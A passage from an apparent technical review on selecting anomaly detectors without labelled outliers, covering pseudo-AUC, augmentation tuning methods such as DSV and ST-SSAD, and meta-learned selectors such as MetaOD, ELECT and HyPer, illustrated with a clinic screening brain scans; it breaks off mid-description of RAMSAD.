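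In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), detectors trained with artificial anomalies always had high, and usually perfect, average precision when validated on known and artificial anomalies, but their average precision on unknown anomalies could be low. The paper does not treat this as a failure of training, because the artificial examples are used to train the detector to treat empty regions of the input space as abnormal, whether or not real anomalies ever appear there. They may work well for that purpose and still be useless for comparing the trained detector with others.

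Tuning can give a detector a similar but smaller advantage. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many settings overfit to noise or adversarial images. When they tuned the seven settings of PLF on noise, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it scored 51.75 on handwritten digits, barely above chance. It scored 78.71 when they tuned it on held-out classes instead. If they had then used noise to compare PLF with detectors that have no settings to tune, PLF would have looked better than it was.

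Fung and colleagues' candidates did not have this problem, because all ten used networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Some detectors trained on artificial outliers may still be the best, so the clinic could keep them on the list and validate them on outliers made in an unrelated way, for example by changing the contrast if the detector was trained on pasted patches. If a detector loses its lead on this second set, the lead probably came from training on similar outliers. Keeping the lead is better evidence that the detector is good, though two sets of artificial outliers can still share features that real ones lack.

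## What does an unlabelled sample from deployment add?

A month of unlabelled scans includes any real outliers that arrived that month. The clinic can use these to compare detectors without knowing which scans are outliers. It treats its known normal scans as one class and all of the month's scans as the other, then computes each candidate detector's AUROC as if those labels were correct.

To see why this works, let $p$ be the share of outliers in the month's scans and $A$ a candidate's true AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1. Draw one known normal scan and one deployment scan at random. With probability $p$ the deployment scan is an outlier, and it then scores higher with probability $A$. Otherwise it is normal. If normal scans have the same distribution in both sets, it then scores higher half the time, counting ties as half. The AUROC of the known normal scans against the whole sample is therefore

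$$M=\frac{1-p}{2}+pA.$$

Since $p$ is the same for every candidate, ranking by $M$ gives the same order as ranking by $A$, and the clinic does not need to know $p$ as long as it is above zero. The known normal scans must not have been used to fit any candidate. Otherwise, a nearest-neighbour detector could find each of those scans at distance zero from itself and reach an $M$ close to 1 whatever the outliers were.

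The idea is older than most research on choosing detectors. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved that the best test for telling normal data from an unlabelled mixture is also the best test for telling normal data from the outliers in it. They used this mainly to train new detectors, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor with a fixed threshold:

$$\text{share of sample flagged}=(1-p)\times\text{false alarm rate}+p\times\text{detection rate}.$$

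If every candidate has a 5% false alarm rate, the one that flags the most deployment scans has the highest detection rate. Normal scans alone could not identify that detector. Detectors A and B disagree in two regions, and the deployment sample shows which region has more scans than expected from normal data.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a more general version in which the reference set is impure too. If a share $q$ of the supposedly normal scans are outliers of the same kind, then

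$$M=\frac{1-(p-q)}{2}+(p-q)A.$$

The ranking stays the same as long as the deployment sample has the larger share of outliers. Menon and colleagues also give evidence that AUROC and balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate) are essentially the only common measures with this property. Someone choosing by accuracy would generally have to estimate the shares of outliers first.

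### How many scans does it take?

Suppose 5% of the deployment scans are outliers and two candidates have true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90. Their values of $M$ are 0.5225 and 0.5200, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0025. With 10,000 scans in each sample, the standard error of $M$ is about 0.004, larger than the gap.

The comparison is more reliable than this suggests, because both candidates score the same scans and their errors partly cancel. When outliers are rare, the correlation $r$ between the two errors is roughly the rank correlation between the candidates' scores on normal scans, which the clinic can measure. The better candidate comes out ahead about 67% of the time if $r=0$ and about 91% of the time if $r=0.9$.

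For a true gap of $\Delta$, the number of scans needed on each side to make the gap in $M$ twice its standard error is roughly

$$n=\frac{4(1-r)}{3(p\Delta)^2}.$$

With $\Delta=0.05$, this gives:

| Share of outliers | Gap in $M$ | Scans needed, $r=0$ | Scans needed, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0100 | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 213,000 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 5.3 million | 530,000 |

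A clinic that does 1,000 scans a month would need 21 months to collect 21,000. Converting $M$ back into a true AUROC divides its error by $p$, so when $p$ is 0.05, an error of 0.004 becomes 0.08. Blanchard and colleagues' bound on a trained detector's extra misses also grows as $1/p$. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) proves a bound with the corresponding factor, $1/(p-q)$, for training on two impure samples.

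Comparing candidates at the working threshold can give a clearer answer, because a high threshold excludes most of the normal scans, which would otherwise add only noise. Suppose 5% of scans are outliers and both candidates have a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 scans, a candidate that detects 80% of outliers would flag about 875, and one that detects 60% would flag about 775. The standard error of that difference is about 50 scans, even if the candidates' errors are independent.

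### When the normal scans change

Now suppose the hospital updates its scanner software and normal scans become slightly brighter. A new normal scan no longer has an even chance of outscoring an old one. If a candidate gives it the higher score with probability $B$, then

$$M=(1-p)B+pA,$$

where $A$ now compares outliers with the old normal scans. $B$ differs between candidates, so the ranking can change. With 5% outliers, a perfect detector that ignores brightness has an $M$ of 0.525. A detector that cannot tell outliers from old normal scans at all, but scores the new normal scans higher 53% of the time, has an $M$ of 0.5285 and wins.

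A larger sample only makes the wrong choice more certain. The clinic can sometimes notice the problem, because without a shift $M$ cannot exceed $(1+p)/2$. If radiologists are confident that outliers make up at most 5% of scans, an $M$ well above 0.525 means that the normal scans have changed or that the candidate was fitted to the reference scans. A smaller shift would pass this check but could still reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, $B=0.503$ is enough to put the candidate with an AUROC of 0.90 ahead of the one with 0.95.

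Drawing the reference scans from the same machine and period as the deployment sample protects better, but someone must then confirm that those scans are normal. If the clinic instead wants scans from the updated machine flagged, those scans count as outliers and the original formula applies with a larger $p$.

### Pseudo-AUC on medical images

*AUCp* tests this method under the name pseudo-AUC, which is an ordinary AUROC computed with every training image labelled normal and every unlabelled image labelled abnormal. The paper derives the mixture formula but also argues, mistakenly, that pseudo-AUC approaches the true AUROC as the normal training set grows. Adding normal training scans only increases the share of assumed labels that are correct, because the number of mislabelled scans stays fixed. By the paper's formula, a candidate with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a pseudo-AUC of 0.5225 at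 5% outliers, however many training scans there are. The mistake doesn't affect selection, which needs only the ranking of candidates.

Using training images as the reference set is riskier, because a network that has memorised them could score every new image as abnormal and so get a perfect pseudo-AUC. The paper rules this out by assuming that the training set contains every feature of normal images. Using held-out normal images instead would be a simpler safeguard.

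In the first experiments, the task is to choose among saved copies of two networks that redraw a brain scan as a healthy one. Each network was saved every 10,000 training steps, up to 400,000. The usual rule is to keep the copy that produces the most realistic healthy brains. The table gives the chosen copy's AUROC on patients not used in training or selection, averaged over two splits.

| Network and task | Chosen by realism | Chosen by pseudo-AUC |
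|---|---|---|
| HealthyGAN, Alzheimer's disease | 0.491 | 0.597 |
| HealthyGAN, headache disorders | 0.770 | 0.809 |
| Brainomaly, Alzheimer's disease | 0.642 | 0.655 |
| Brainomaly, headache disorders | 0.880 | 0.896 |

Pseudo-AUC did not do better in every comparison, although the text says it consistently did. On one split, when Brainomaly was tested on the same headache patients used for selection, the copy chosen by pseudo-AUC scored 0.863 and the copy chosen by realism scored 0.912. That gap corresponds to a difference of only 0.02 in pseudo-AUC, which sampling error could easily produce with about 250 patients.

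A second set of experiments covers seven collections of X-rays, scans and other medical images. For six types of autoencoder, choosing by pseudo-AUC gave a better copy than choosing by reconstruction error in 31 of 42 comparisons and a worse one in seven, but the average gain was only 0.01. The gains over keeping the last copy were much larger for some detectors trained on artificial anomalies. For one that learns from patches swapped between images, the last copy ranked most brain tumours as more normal than healthy brains and scored 0.293, while the copy selected using pseudo-AUC scored 0.888.

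On another tumour collection, BraTS21, using pseudo-AUC lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.812. Across saved copies, the correlation between pseudo-AUC and true AUROC was above 0.94 for all four detectors on one set of chest X-rays, but only 0.41 for one detector on BraTS21. This is probably because the normal images in the training and test sets scored differently, which makes the formula invalid. Sampling error is probably too small to explain the weak correlation, because that detector's copies ranged at least from 0.51 to 0.76 in true AUROC.

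These tests are also much easier than the clinic's problem. Between 39% and 70% of the unlabelled images were abnormal. At 50%, a true AUC gap of 0.05 between two detectors becomes a pseudo-AUC gap of 0.025, ten times the gap at 5%. The paper's simulations confirm that pseudo-AUC falls towards 0.5 as outliers become rare. Yet the paper treats an unlabelled set as sufficient if it contains at least one abnormal image. With one outlier among 10,000 scans, the pseudo-AUCs of a perfect detector and a useless one would differ by 0.00005.

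### A hidden setting in self-supervised detectors

Unlabelled data can also help to choose how a detector is trained. Some self-supervised detectors, such as CutPaste, learn to spot altered images. The alteration is called an augmentation, and its type and strength are settings to choose. In one test on photographs of carpet, changing only the size of a blacked-out patch moved the AUROC from 0.242 to 0.815.

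Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) studied this in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, using three kinds of detector on 420 tasks. In some tasks they made the anomalies themselves, so they knew exactly how well the augmentation matched them. When the anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained on flipped images reached 0.98 and one trained on images with missing patches reached 0.67. Detectors trained with several of the mismatched augmentations did significantly worse than a similar detector trained without augmentation.

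When training outliers only partly match those in deployment, average detection can improve while some outliers become harder to detect. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated aeroplanes improved average detection, mainly of birds, frogs and deer. Cars and trucks, which were easier than those animals to detect with the plain detector, became harder to detect.

Yoo and colleagues argue that published results overstate progress because researchers pick a different augmentation for each dataset without a justification a real user could follow. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* objects more directly that many recent studies in its field used label information to choose settings. A detector's published AUROC may therefore benefit from a choice the clinic cannot make.

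### Matching the augmentation to the sample

If a good augmentation resembles the real outliers, unlabelled data should help find it, because normal and augmented images together should then look like the deployment sample, which also mixes normal images and outliers. *DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a proxy validation loss for choosing among trained detectors.

Each detector converts an image into an embedding, a vector of features. Let $T$, $G$ and $U$ be the embeddings of the normal training images, their altered copies and the unlabelled images, and let $d$ be the average distance between members of two sets. DSV first computes

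$$L_{\text{dis}}=\frac{d(T\cup G,\,U)}{d(T,G)},$$

which is lower when the real outliers lie close to the line between normal and altered images. It then computes $L_{\text{sep}}$, the spread of the unlabelled embeddings along that line, also divided by $d(T,G)$. A large spread suggests that some unlabelled images lie far out, near the altered ones. The final loss is $L_{\text{dis}}-L_{\text{sep}}/L_{\text{dis}}$, and lower is better. The explanation calls for capping $L_{\text{sep}}$ at ½, its supposed optimum, although the published formula has a maximum where a cap needs a minimum.

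That optimum is right only if half the unlabelled images are outliers. In Yoo and colleagues' simplified case, where each group is a single point, altered images that match the outliers perfectly give $L_{\text{sep}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.22 with 5% outliers. Altered images that go only halfway to the outliers give 0.44 and, with the cap, a better final loss (−0.24 against 0.06). DSV may therefore choose augmentations that are too mild when outliers are rare.

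Its results on 21 industrial inspection tasks were good. The candidates differed only in patch size, with 17 sizes for each augmentation.

| Augmentation | Average of all sizes | Random baseline | HITS | DSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch (CutOut) | 0.739 | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.813 |
| Patch of average colour (CutAvg) | 0.739 | 0.817 | 0.742 | 0.806 |
| Soft-edged dark patch (CutDiff) | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.777 | 0.811 |
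| Pasted patch (CutPaste) | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.884 |

DSV beat the consensus measure HITS every time, but lost to the random baseline on CutAvg. It also requires training every candidate first, which takes a lot of compute when there are several settings to tune.

ST-SSAD, which Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe, tunes the augmentation during training instead. It alternates between improving the detector on the current altered images and adjusting the augmentation to lower a validation loss. It computes that loss as follows:

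1. Embed the normal, altered and unlabelled images with the current detector.
2. Subtract the mean of all these embeddings, then rescale them so that their average squared distance from the centre is 1.
3. Find the centre of the normal images, $\mu_T$, and of the altered ones, $\mu_G$.
4. Average each unlabelled image's distances to the two centres:

$$L_{\text{val}}=\frac{1}{2|U|}\sum_{z\in U}\big(\lVert z-\mu_T\rVert+\lVert z-\mu_G\rVert\big).$$

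Without the rescaling in step 2, a detector could reduce the loss to zero by shrinking every embedding to the same point. Rescaling also helps identify the right strength. Suppose embeddings are single numbers. The normal training image is at 0, and the two unlabelled images are a normal one at 0 and an outlier at 2.

| Position of altered image | Loss without rescaling | Loss with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
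| 1 (too mild) | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 2 (matches the outlier) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (too strong) | 2.00 | 1.21 |

Here too, half the unlabelled images are outliers. If the share is 5% and the three sets are equally large, the matching augmentation has a loss of 1.05, compared with 0.39 for one that leaves images unchanged. The match is then only a local minimum, so the result depends on where the search starts. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that a worse match can have a lower loss. They run the search from four starting points and keep the detector whose scores vary most on the unlabelled data. This spread is an internal measure, and a large spread does not guarantee that the high scores belong to outliers.

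The tests used 23 types of industrial defect and 18 pairs of digits from photographs of house numbers, where one digit was normal and the other was the anomaly. Averaging the published AUROCs over the tasks gives:

| Method | Defects | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, no augmentation | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Random setting, fixed before training | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Random setting, redrawn during training | 0.68 | 0.71 |
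| ST-SSAD | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ST-SSAD with a simpler update rule | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Like ST-SSAD, the random rows use a soft-edged dark patch for defects and a rotation for digits. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly, ST-SSAD learned to rotate images by 180 degrees and reached 0.94.

On defects, its lead over redrawing the setting at random was not significant ($p=0.07$). Yoo and colleagues suggest a simpler update rule that requires less computation and ignores how a change in the augmentation will change the detector, but on digits it performed barely above chance. The evidence for rescaling is also weaker than they imply, because they removed rescaling only from a version that used a different distance. Removing it lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.65 on defects and did not lower it on digits.

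Tuning cannot help if the augmentation cannot imitate the outliers. ST-SSAD's patch only darkens an image, and oil stains on tiles are brighter than their surroundings, so the method scored just 0.55 on them. On metal fragments in carpet it scored 0.08, ranking nearly all the defects as more normal than intact carpet, while a detector without augmentation scored 0.74. Each task also had its own unlabelled set with only one type of anomaly, whereas a clinic's sample may contain both CT scans and scans with stroke lesions. The single centre $\mu_G$ could then fall between the two types and match neither. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, addresses the same tuning problem for time series, where anomalies can be spikes, breaks or changes in trend.

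DSV and ST-SSAD, like pseudo-AUC, assume that normal images stay the same. After the scanner update, they could match the unlabelled sample by learning to brighten images, and the resulting detector would flag healthy patients from the updated machine. Their losses also apply only to detectors trained on altered images, whereas pseudo-AUC can compare any detectors that produce scores. ST-SSAD's tests do not include choosing the augmentation by pseudo-AUC, which would need no extra data.

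## How does a selector learn from past datasets?

A learned selector relies on labelled past datasets, such as archives in which other hospitals have marked every corrupt or misfiled brain scan. The clinic assumes that the candidate detectors that work best on similar archives will also work best on its own. Researchers call this approach meta-learning.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Fill in the performance matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the measured performance of candidate $j$ on past dataset $i$.
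2. Choose a measure of similarity between datasets that needs no labels.
3. Use it to judge which past datasets the new one resembles.
4. Pick the candidate that did best on those.

Most of the selectors below fit one formula. They give each past dataset $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and pick the candidate

$$\hat c=\arg\max_j\sum_i w_iP_{ij}.$$

Filling in the matrix is slow, since testing 302 candidates on 62 datasets takes 18,724 runs. But the matrix needs to be filled in only once, and a selector can then reuse it for every new dataset.

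### Global best and nearest dataset

The simplest rule, global best, gives every past dataset the same weight and so ignores the new one. Nearest-dataset selection puts all the weight on the past dataset most similar to the new one. ISAC sorts the past datasets into clusters, then gives equal weight to those in the new dataset's cluster and none to the rest.

An invented matrix of average precision (AP) shows what is at stake:

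| Past dataset | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Global best picks the autoencoder, which has a regret of 0.3 on dataset 1 and 0.2 on dataset 2. If a new dataset behaves exactly like dataset 1 and the similarity measure matches it to dataset 1, nearest-dataset selection picks LOF and has no regret. If the measure wrongly matches a dataset that behaves like dataset 2 to dataset 1, LOF's regret is 0.7. Nearest-dataset selection is therefore worth using only if the similarity measure is usually right.

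### MetaOD

*Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2021) introduces MetaOD, a system that learns from the matrix how much each kind of similarity should count. MetaOD treats selection like film recommendation. Each past dataset is like a viewer who has rated every film, each candidate is like a film, and the new dataset is like a new viewer who has rated none.

MetaOD starts by summarising each dataset as a list of meta-features. Some are ordinary statistics of the columns, such as variance and skewness. Others, called landmarkers, come from running four fast detectors on the data. They include how unbalanced an isolation forest's trees are and the largest gap between consecutive outlier scores. Landmarkers should carry more information about the outliers than column statistics do, because column statistics are computed mostly from normal rows.

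The next step approximates the performance matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, $P\approx UV^\top$. Each dataset gets a row of $k$ numbers in $U$, each candidate gets a row of $k$ numbers in $V$, and multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up gives the candidate's predicted score on that dataset. With $k=2$, these factors reproduce the invented matrix exactly:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
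|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dataset 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LOF | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Isolation forest | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For example, the prediction for LOF on dataset 3 is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$. One might interpret factor 1 as "outliers just outside tight clusters" and factor 2 as "isolated outliers", although these interpretations are not part of the algorithm.

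Recommender systems often fit such factors by minimising squared error. Selection needs only the top candidate, so MetaOD maximises a ranking measure called discounted cumulative gain (DCG). If $r_{ij}$ is the predicted rank of candidate $j$ on dataset $i$, with 1 the best, then

$$\mathrm{DCG}_i=\sum_j\frac{2^{P_{ij}}-1}{\log_2(1+r_{ij})}.$$

On dataset 1, the correct order (LOF, autoencoder, isolation forest) has a DCG of 1.27. Swapping the bottom two lowers it to 1.22, and swapping the top two lowers it to 1.14, so mistakes near the top reduce DCG more.

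Ranks change in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. MetaOD therefore replaces each rank with a smooth approximation,

$$r_{ij}\approx\sum_k\sigma(\hat P_{ik}-\hat P_{ij}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\hat P=UV^\top$. Each candidate $k$ with a much higher predicted score than $j$ adds nearly 1 to $j$'s rank, and each one with a much lower score adds nearly 0. The algorithm improves $U$ and $V$ in turn. It starts $U$ from a compressed version of the meta-features, because training from random values was less stable.

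The new dataset has no row in $P$ and hence none in $U$. MetaOD predicts its row of $U$ from its compressed meta-features, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the past datasets. Suppose the forest predicts $(0.7, 0.3)$ for the clinic's archive. The predicted scores are 0.66 for LOF, 0.60 for the autoencoder and 0.38 for isolation forest, so MetaOD picks LOF. Global best would pick the autoencoder. So would nearest-dataset selection if it measured distance between these factors, because dataset 3 is the closest.

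A random forest can only output weighted averages of its training examples. Here $(0.7, 0.3)$ is 40% of dataset 1's row plus 60% of dataset 3's, so MetaOD also fits the general formula, except that it averages rows of $UV^\top$ instead of $P$. Because DCG uses the predicted scores only to rank detectors, the scores are not estimates of AP, and MetaOD recommends a detector without indicating how well it will work.

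Selection is quick because only the four landmarkers have to run on the new data. An earlier version, *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2020), reports a median time of 0.48 seconds.

### Related and unrelated past datasets

Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu tested MetaOD on two collections of datasets, with 302 candidate detectors of eight types. The related collection contains five versions of each of 20 source datasets, so every test dataset had four other versions of the same source among the past datasets. The unrelated collection contains 62 datasets from three public repositories. The table gives the mean AP of the detectors each rule chose. The two columns cannot be compared with each other because AP depends on how rare outliers are.

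| Choice | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOD | 0.204 | 0.338 |
| Direct regression from meta-features to performance | 0.197 | 0.281 |
| Nearest dataset | 0.194 | 0.270 |
| Isolation forest | 0.154 | 0.320 |
| Global best | 0.152 | 0.314 |
| LOF | 0.128 | 0.215 |
| Random candidate | – | 0.258 |

MetaOD's choice was not significantly worse than the 4th best of the 302 candidates on related data ($p=0.09$), or than the 58th best on unrelated data ($p=0.05$). In both cases, that candidate had a higher mean AP than MetaOD's choice (0.219 and 0.351).

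On related data, MetaOD clearly beat isolation forest ($p=0.009$). Nearest-dataset selection also beat isolation forest on average, and it did not differ significantly from MetaOD ($p=0.30$). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a closely related dataset in the matrix, which even a crude rule can find. The $p$-values on related data are somewhat too low, because the test treats 100 datasets from 20 sources as independent.

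On unrelated data, the ranking of the simple rules reverses. Nearest-dataset selection drops almost to the level of a random choice, while global best does much better. MetaOD still beats global best ($p=0.003$), but its lead over isolation forest is not significant ($p=0.11$). MetaOD is also sensitive to its training procedure. A variant that kept $U$ fixed at the compressed meta-features scored 0.259, the same as choosing at random.

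If the other hospitals use the same scanners and make the same filing errors, the clinic's situation is like that of the related collection. If the clinic has only public tables about wine, spam and satellite images, MetaOD may offer little advantage over an isolation forest.

### When similar data hide different outliers

In *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Zhao and colleagues object to relying on meta-features at all. Most points in a dataset are normal, so meta-features mainly describe the normal data. Archives from two hospitals with the same scanner and similar patients will have similar meta-features, even if one contains misfiled heart scans and the other contains faint software faults. These two kinds of outlier may call for different detectors.

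Their method, ELECT, counts two datasets as similar if the candidates perform similarly on both. For each pair of candidates, it compares the performance gap on one dataset with the gap on the other. If these gaps are $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$, the pair's weight $w$ is the one with the smaller absolute value divided by the other, so it is positive when the datasets agree about which candidate is better and negative when they disagree. (If both gaps are zero, the weight is 1.) The similarity of the datasets is

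$$\tau=\frac{\sum w}{\sum|w|},$$

summed over all pairs. In the invented matrix, datasets 1 and 2 rank the three candidates in opposite orders, so $\tau=-1$. Datasets 1 and 3 have $\tau=-0.14$.

Nobody can compute the gaps on a new dataset without labels, so ELECT estimates them. It computes internal measures, including ModelCentrality and HITS, for each candidate on the past datasets, and trains a model to predict the performance gap between two candidates from these measures. The measures did poorly when Ma and colleagues used them to pick candidates directly. ELECT's use of them is less demanding, because they only have to help find similar past datasets, where the true performances are known.

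The internal measures require running candidates on the new data. To limit the cost, ELECT works in rounds:

1. Run seven candidates, chosen because each did best or worst on many past datasets.
2. Estimate the gaps between them and find the five most similar past datasets.
3. Choose one more candidate to run, and return to step 2.

For step 3, let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of candidate $j$'s performance on the five similar datasets, and $\mu^*$ the highest mean among candidates it has already run. ELECT runs the candidate with the largest expected improvement,

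$$\mathrm{EI}_j=\sigma_j\big[u_j\Phi(u_j)+\varphi(u_j)\big],\qquad u_j=\frac{\mu_j-\mu^*}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Two candidates whose means equal $\mu^*$ have an EI of 0.04 and 0.08 if their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2. The rule favours the more variable one because its results can reveal more about which datasets are really similar. The final choice is the candidate with the best average on the five datasets, even if ELECT never ran it on the new data.

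On the Waveform dataset, ELECT's choice improved from the 77th best candidate after one round to the 38th best after 49. The improvement was not steady. ELECT had already reached the 38th best in round 31, but it fell back to the 50th best in round 32. A user who stops early may therefore get a noticeably better or worse candidate by stopping one round sooner or later.

The tests used 297 candidates, and on 39 public datasets ELECT's choice was comparable to the 55th best. ELECT was significantly better than isolation forest ($p=0.0008$), which MetaOD had not significantly beaten on its own collection of unrelated datasets. ELECT was also better than predicting performance directly from the internal measures ($p=0.002$), so using similar past datasets does help. But it did not significantly beat MetaOD ($p=0.28$), ModelCentrality ($p=0.14$) or HITS ($p=0.21$). Its advantage over ModelCentrality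 and HITS is mainly speed, because they need to run all 297 candidates, while ELECT ran at most about 50 and took 47 seconds on average.

Zhao and colleagues designed the other test to expose the weakness of meta-features. They took 10 datasets and planted three types of outlier in each: isolated points, points that are unusual only for their neighbourhood, and clusters. The closest matches by meta-features were then datasets with the same normal data but the wrong type of outlier. ELECT's choice was comparable to the 32nd best candidate and had an average rank of 55. MetaOD and the other four selectors that use meta-features all had average ranks above 130, and a random choice would average 149. The test confirms that meta-features can mislead a selector badly, but it doesn't show how often they do, because real archives rarely contain such matched sets. On the 39 public datasets the average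 ranks were much closer, at 90 for ELECT and 99 for MetaOD.

### Searching settings that are not on a list

MetaOD and ELECT choose from a finite list, so they cannot recommend a setting that nobody tried on the past datasets. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) removes this restriction for one detector at a time. Its method, HPOD, trains a model on the past datasets to predict AP from the detector's settings, the dataset's meta-features and the internal measures of the detector's scores. An ordinary search for good settings then uses the predicted AP in place of the true AP, which can't be computed without labels.

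Each prediction requires running the detector, because the internal measures depend on its scores. HPOD therefore fits a faster model that predicts the outcome from the settings alone, along with its uncertainty, and uses expected improvement to decide which setting to run next. The search starts from settings that did well on the most similar past dataset. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, the search raised LOF's AP from 0.287 to 0.357 in 30 rounds, while the best of 200 listed settings reached 0.361.

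Across 39 datasets, HPOD was significantly better than MetaOD for all three detectors tested: LOF, isolation forest and a type of autoencoder. Zhao and Akoglu report that HPOD improved on the default settings by 58% for LOF and 66% for isolation forest. These percentages refer to the rank of the chosen setting, not to AP, so they do not show how many more outliers HPOD found. The default settings had the worst average rank of all the rules, worse than choosing at random.

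Neural detectors have more settings and take longer to train, so even 30 trial runs can take a lot of compute. HyPer, the method in *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, avoids most of the training by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Given an autoencoder's settings, such as the number and width of its layers, the hypernetwork outputs weights for that autoencoder. The output is always large enough for the largest allowed autoencoder, and a mask zeros out the weights that smaller ones don't need. One hypernetwork can replace many separately trained detectors, though its weights only approximate those from full training.

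HyPer also learns a proxy validation function, $f_{\text{val}}$, from past labelled datasets. It predicts AUROC from the settings, a learned summary of the data and a learned summary of the outlier scores. The learned summaries replace the hand-made meta-features and internal measures that HPOD uses. For a new dataset, HyPer trains the hypernetwork on settings close to the current ones, $\lambda$, then moves $\lambda$ and the search width $\sigma$ to increase

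$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[f_{\text{val}}(\lambda+\epsilon)\big]+\tau H(\sigma),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random step of typical size $\sigma$. The entropy $H$ grows with $\sigma$, so the second term keeps the search from narrowing too soon, and the constant $\tau$ sets its importance. The two stages alternate until the best predicted AUROC has not improved for three rounds.

The main test used public data tables, 35 according to the text and 34 in the published results. It reports each choice's rank among the settings, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Averaging the published AUROCs gives a noticeably different picture:

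| Choice | Mean rank | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HyPer | 0.295 | 0.760 |
| ELECT | 0.362 | 0.740 |
| MetaOD | 0.392 | 0.709 |
| Global best | 0.467 | 0.746 |
| Nearest dataset | 0.522 | 0.728 |
| Random settings | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| Default settings | 0.595 | 0.683 |

HyPer leads on both measures and took 14 minutes per dataset on average, compared with 59 for ELECT. Its lead over ELECT in rank is significant only at the 10% level ($p=0.08$).

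Global best is only fourth by rank, but its mean AUROC is higher than ELECT's. MetaOD's mean AUROC is lower than that of a random choice, entirely because of three bad picks. On the Shuttle dataset, for instance, its choice scored 0.553, while random settings averaged 0.946. Rank doesn't reflect the size of such failures because it ignores how much performance drops with each lost place. For a monitor that has to catch dangerous inputs, one such failure matters more than many small improvements, and global best is less prone to these failures.

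Some of these results may overstate how well the learned selectors work. Like Ma and colleagues' collection, the public collections used by HyPer and ELECT contain some datasets in two versions, so a selector can be tested on one version after learning from the other. To get the same benefit, the clinic would need a past dataset that is just as similar to its own archive.

In the same paper, HyPer had less of an advantage over random settings when the new data did not resemble its training data. After training on tasks with the handwritten digits 0 to 5, it tuned detectors for eight tasks with the digits 6 to 9. It beat the average of random settings on all eight, with a mean AUROC of 0.82 against 0.72. When it trained on digits and then tuned detectors for pictures of clothing, it beat the average of random settings on only two of five tasks, and the means were almost equal (0.845 and 0.842).

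The five tables where HyPer trailed the best alternative by the most also had meta-features less similar than average to those of the training datasets. On one of them, Wilt, HyPer's choice had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, while the default settings reached 0.51. The clinic could compute its own data's similarity to the training datasets without labels and treat a low value as a warning. A high value is less reassuring because, as ELECT argues, datasets with similar normal data can have different outliers.

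### Tests on time series

The largest comparisons of learned selectors use time series, such as heart traces or machine readings, in which the detector has to find abnormal stretches. The selectors work the same way. *MSAD* (2025) treats selection as classification, training a model to predict which detector is most likely to do best on a given series. This is simple, but labelling each series with only its best detector discards the rest of the performance matrix. For dataset 1 in the invented example, ordinary classification would count the autoencoder and isolation forest as equally wrong, although their regrets are 0.3 and 0.7.

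Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025), in *TSB-AutoAD*, compared learned selectors with other automated methods on time series from nine fields. Selectors that use past datasets were fast but did badly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The benchmark's accompanying tool, which the same researchers present in *EasyAD* (2025), covers 20 automated methods and 70 variants. In a conference tutorial, Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues stress how hard it is for automated methods to beat a random choice of detector. That warning applies to both learned selectors and methods that don't use past labels.

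Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on unfamiliar data directly in *Retrieval Over Training*. They compared their new method, RAMSAD, with 25 other automated methods, using 32 detectors and 870 series from the same nine fields. In the familiar test, the past and new series came from the same fields. In the unfamiliar test, they removed one field at a time from the past data and selected detectors for its series using the other eight.

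RAMSAD returns to the simplest idea, nearest-dataset selection, with a better measure of similarity. It cuts each series into segments of up to 8,192 points, and a network pretrained on many time series turns each segment into a vector. For every segment of the new series, it looks up the closest stored segments. It then gives each past series $T$ the score

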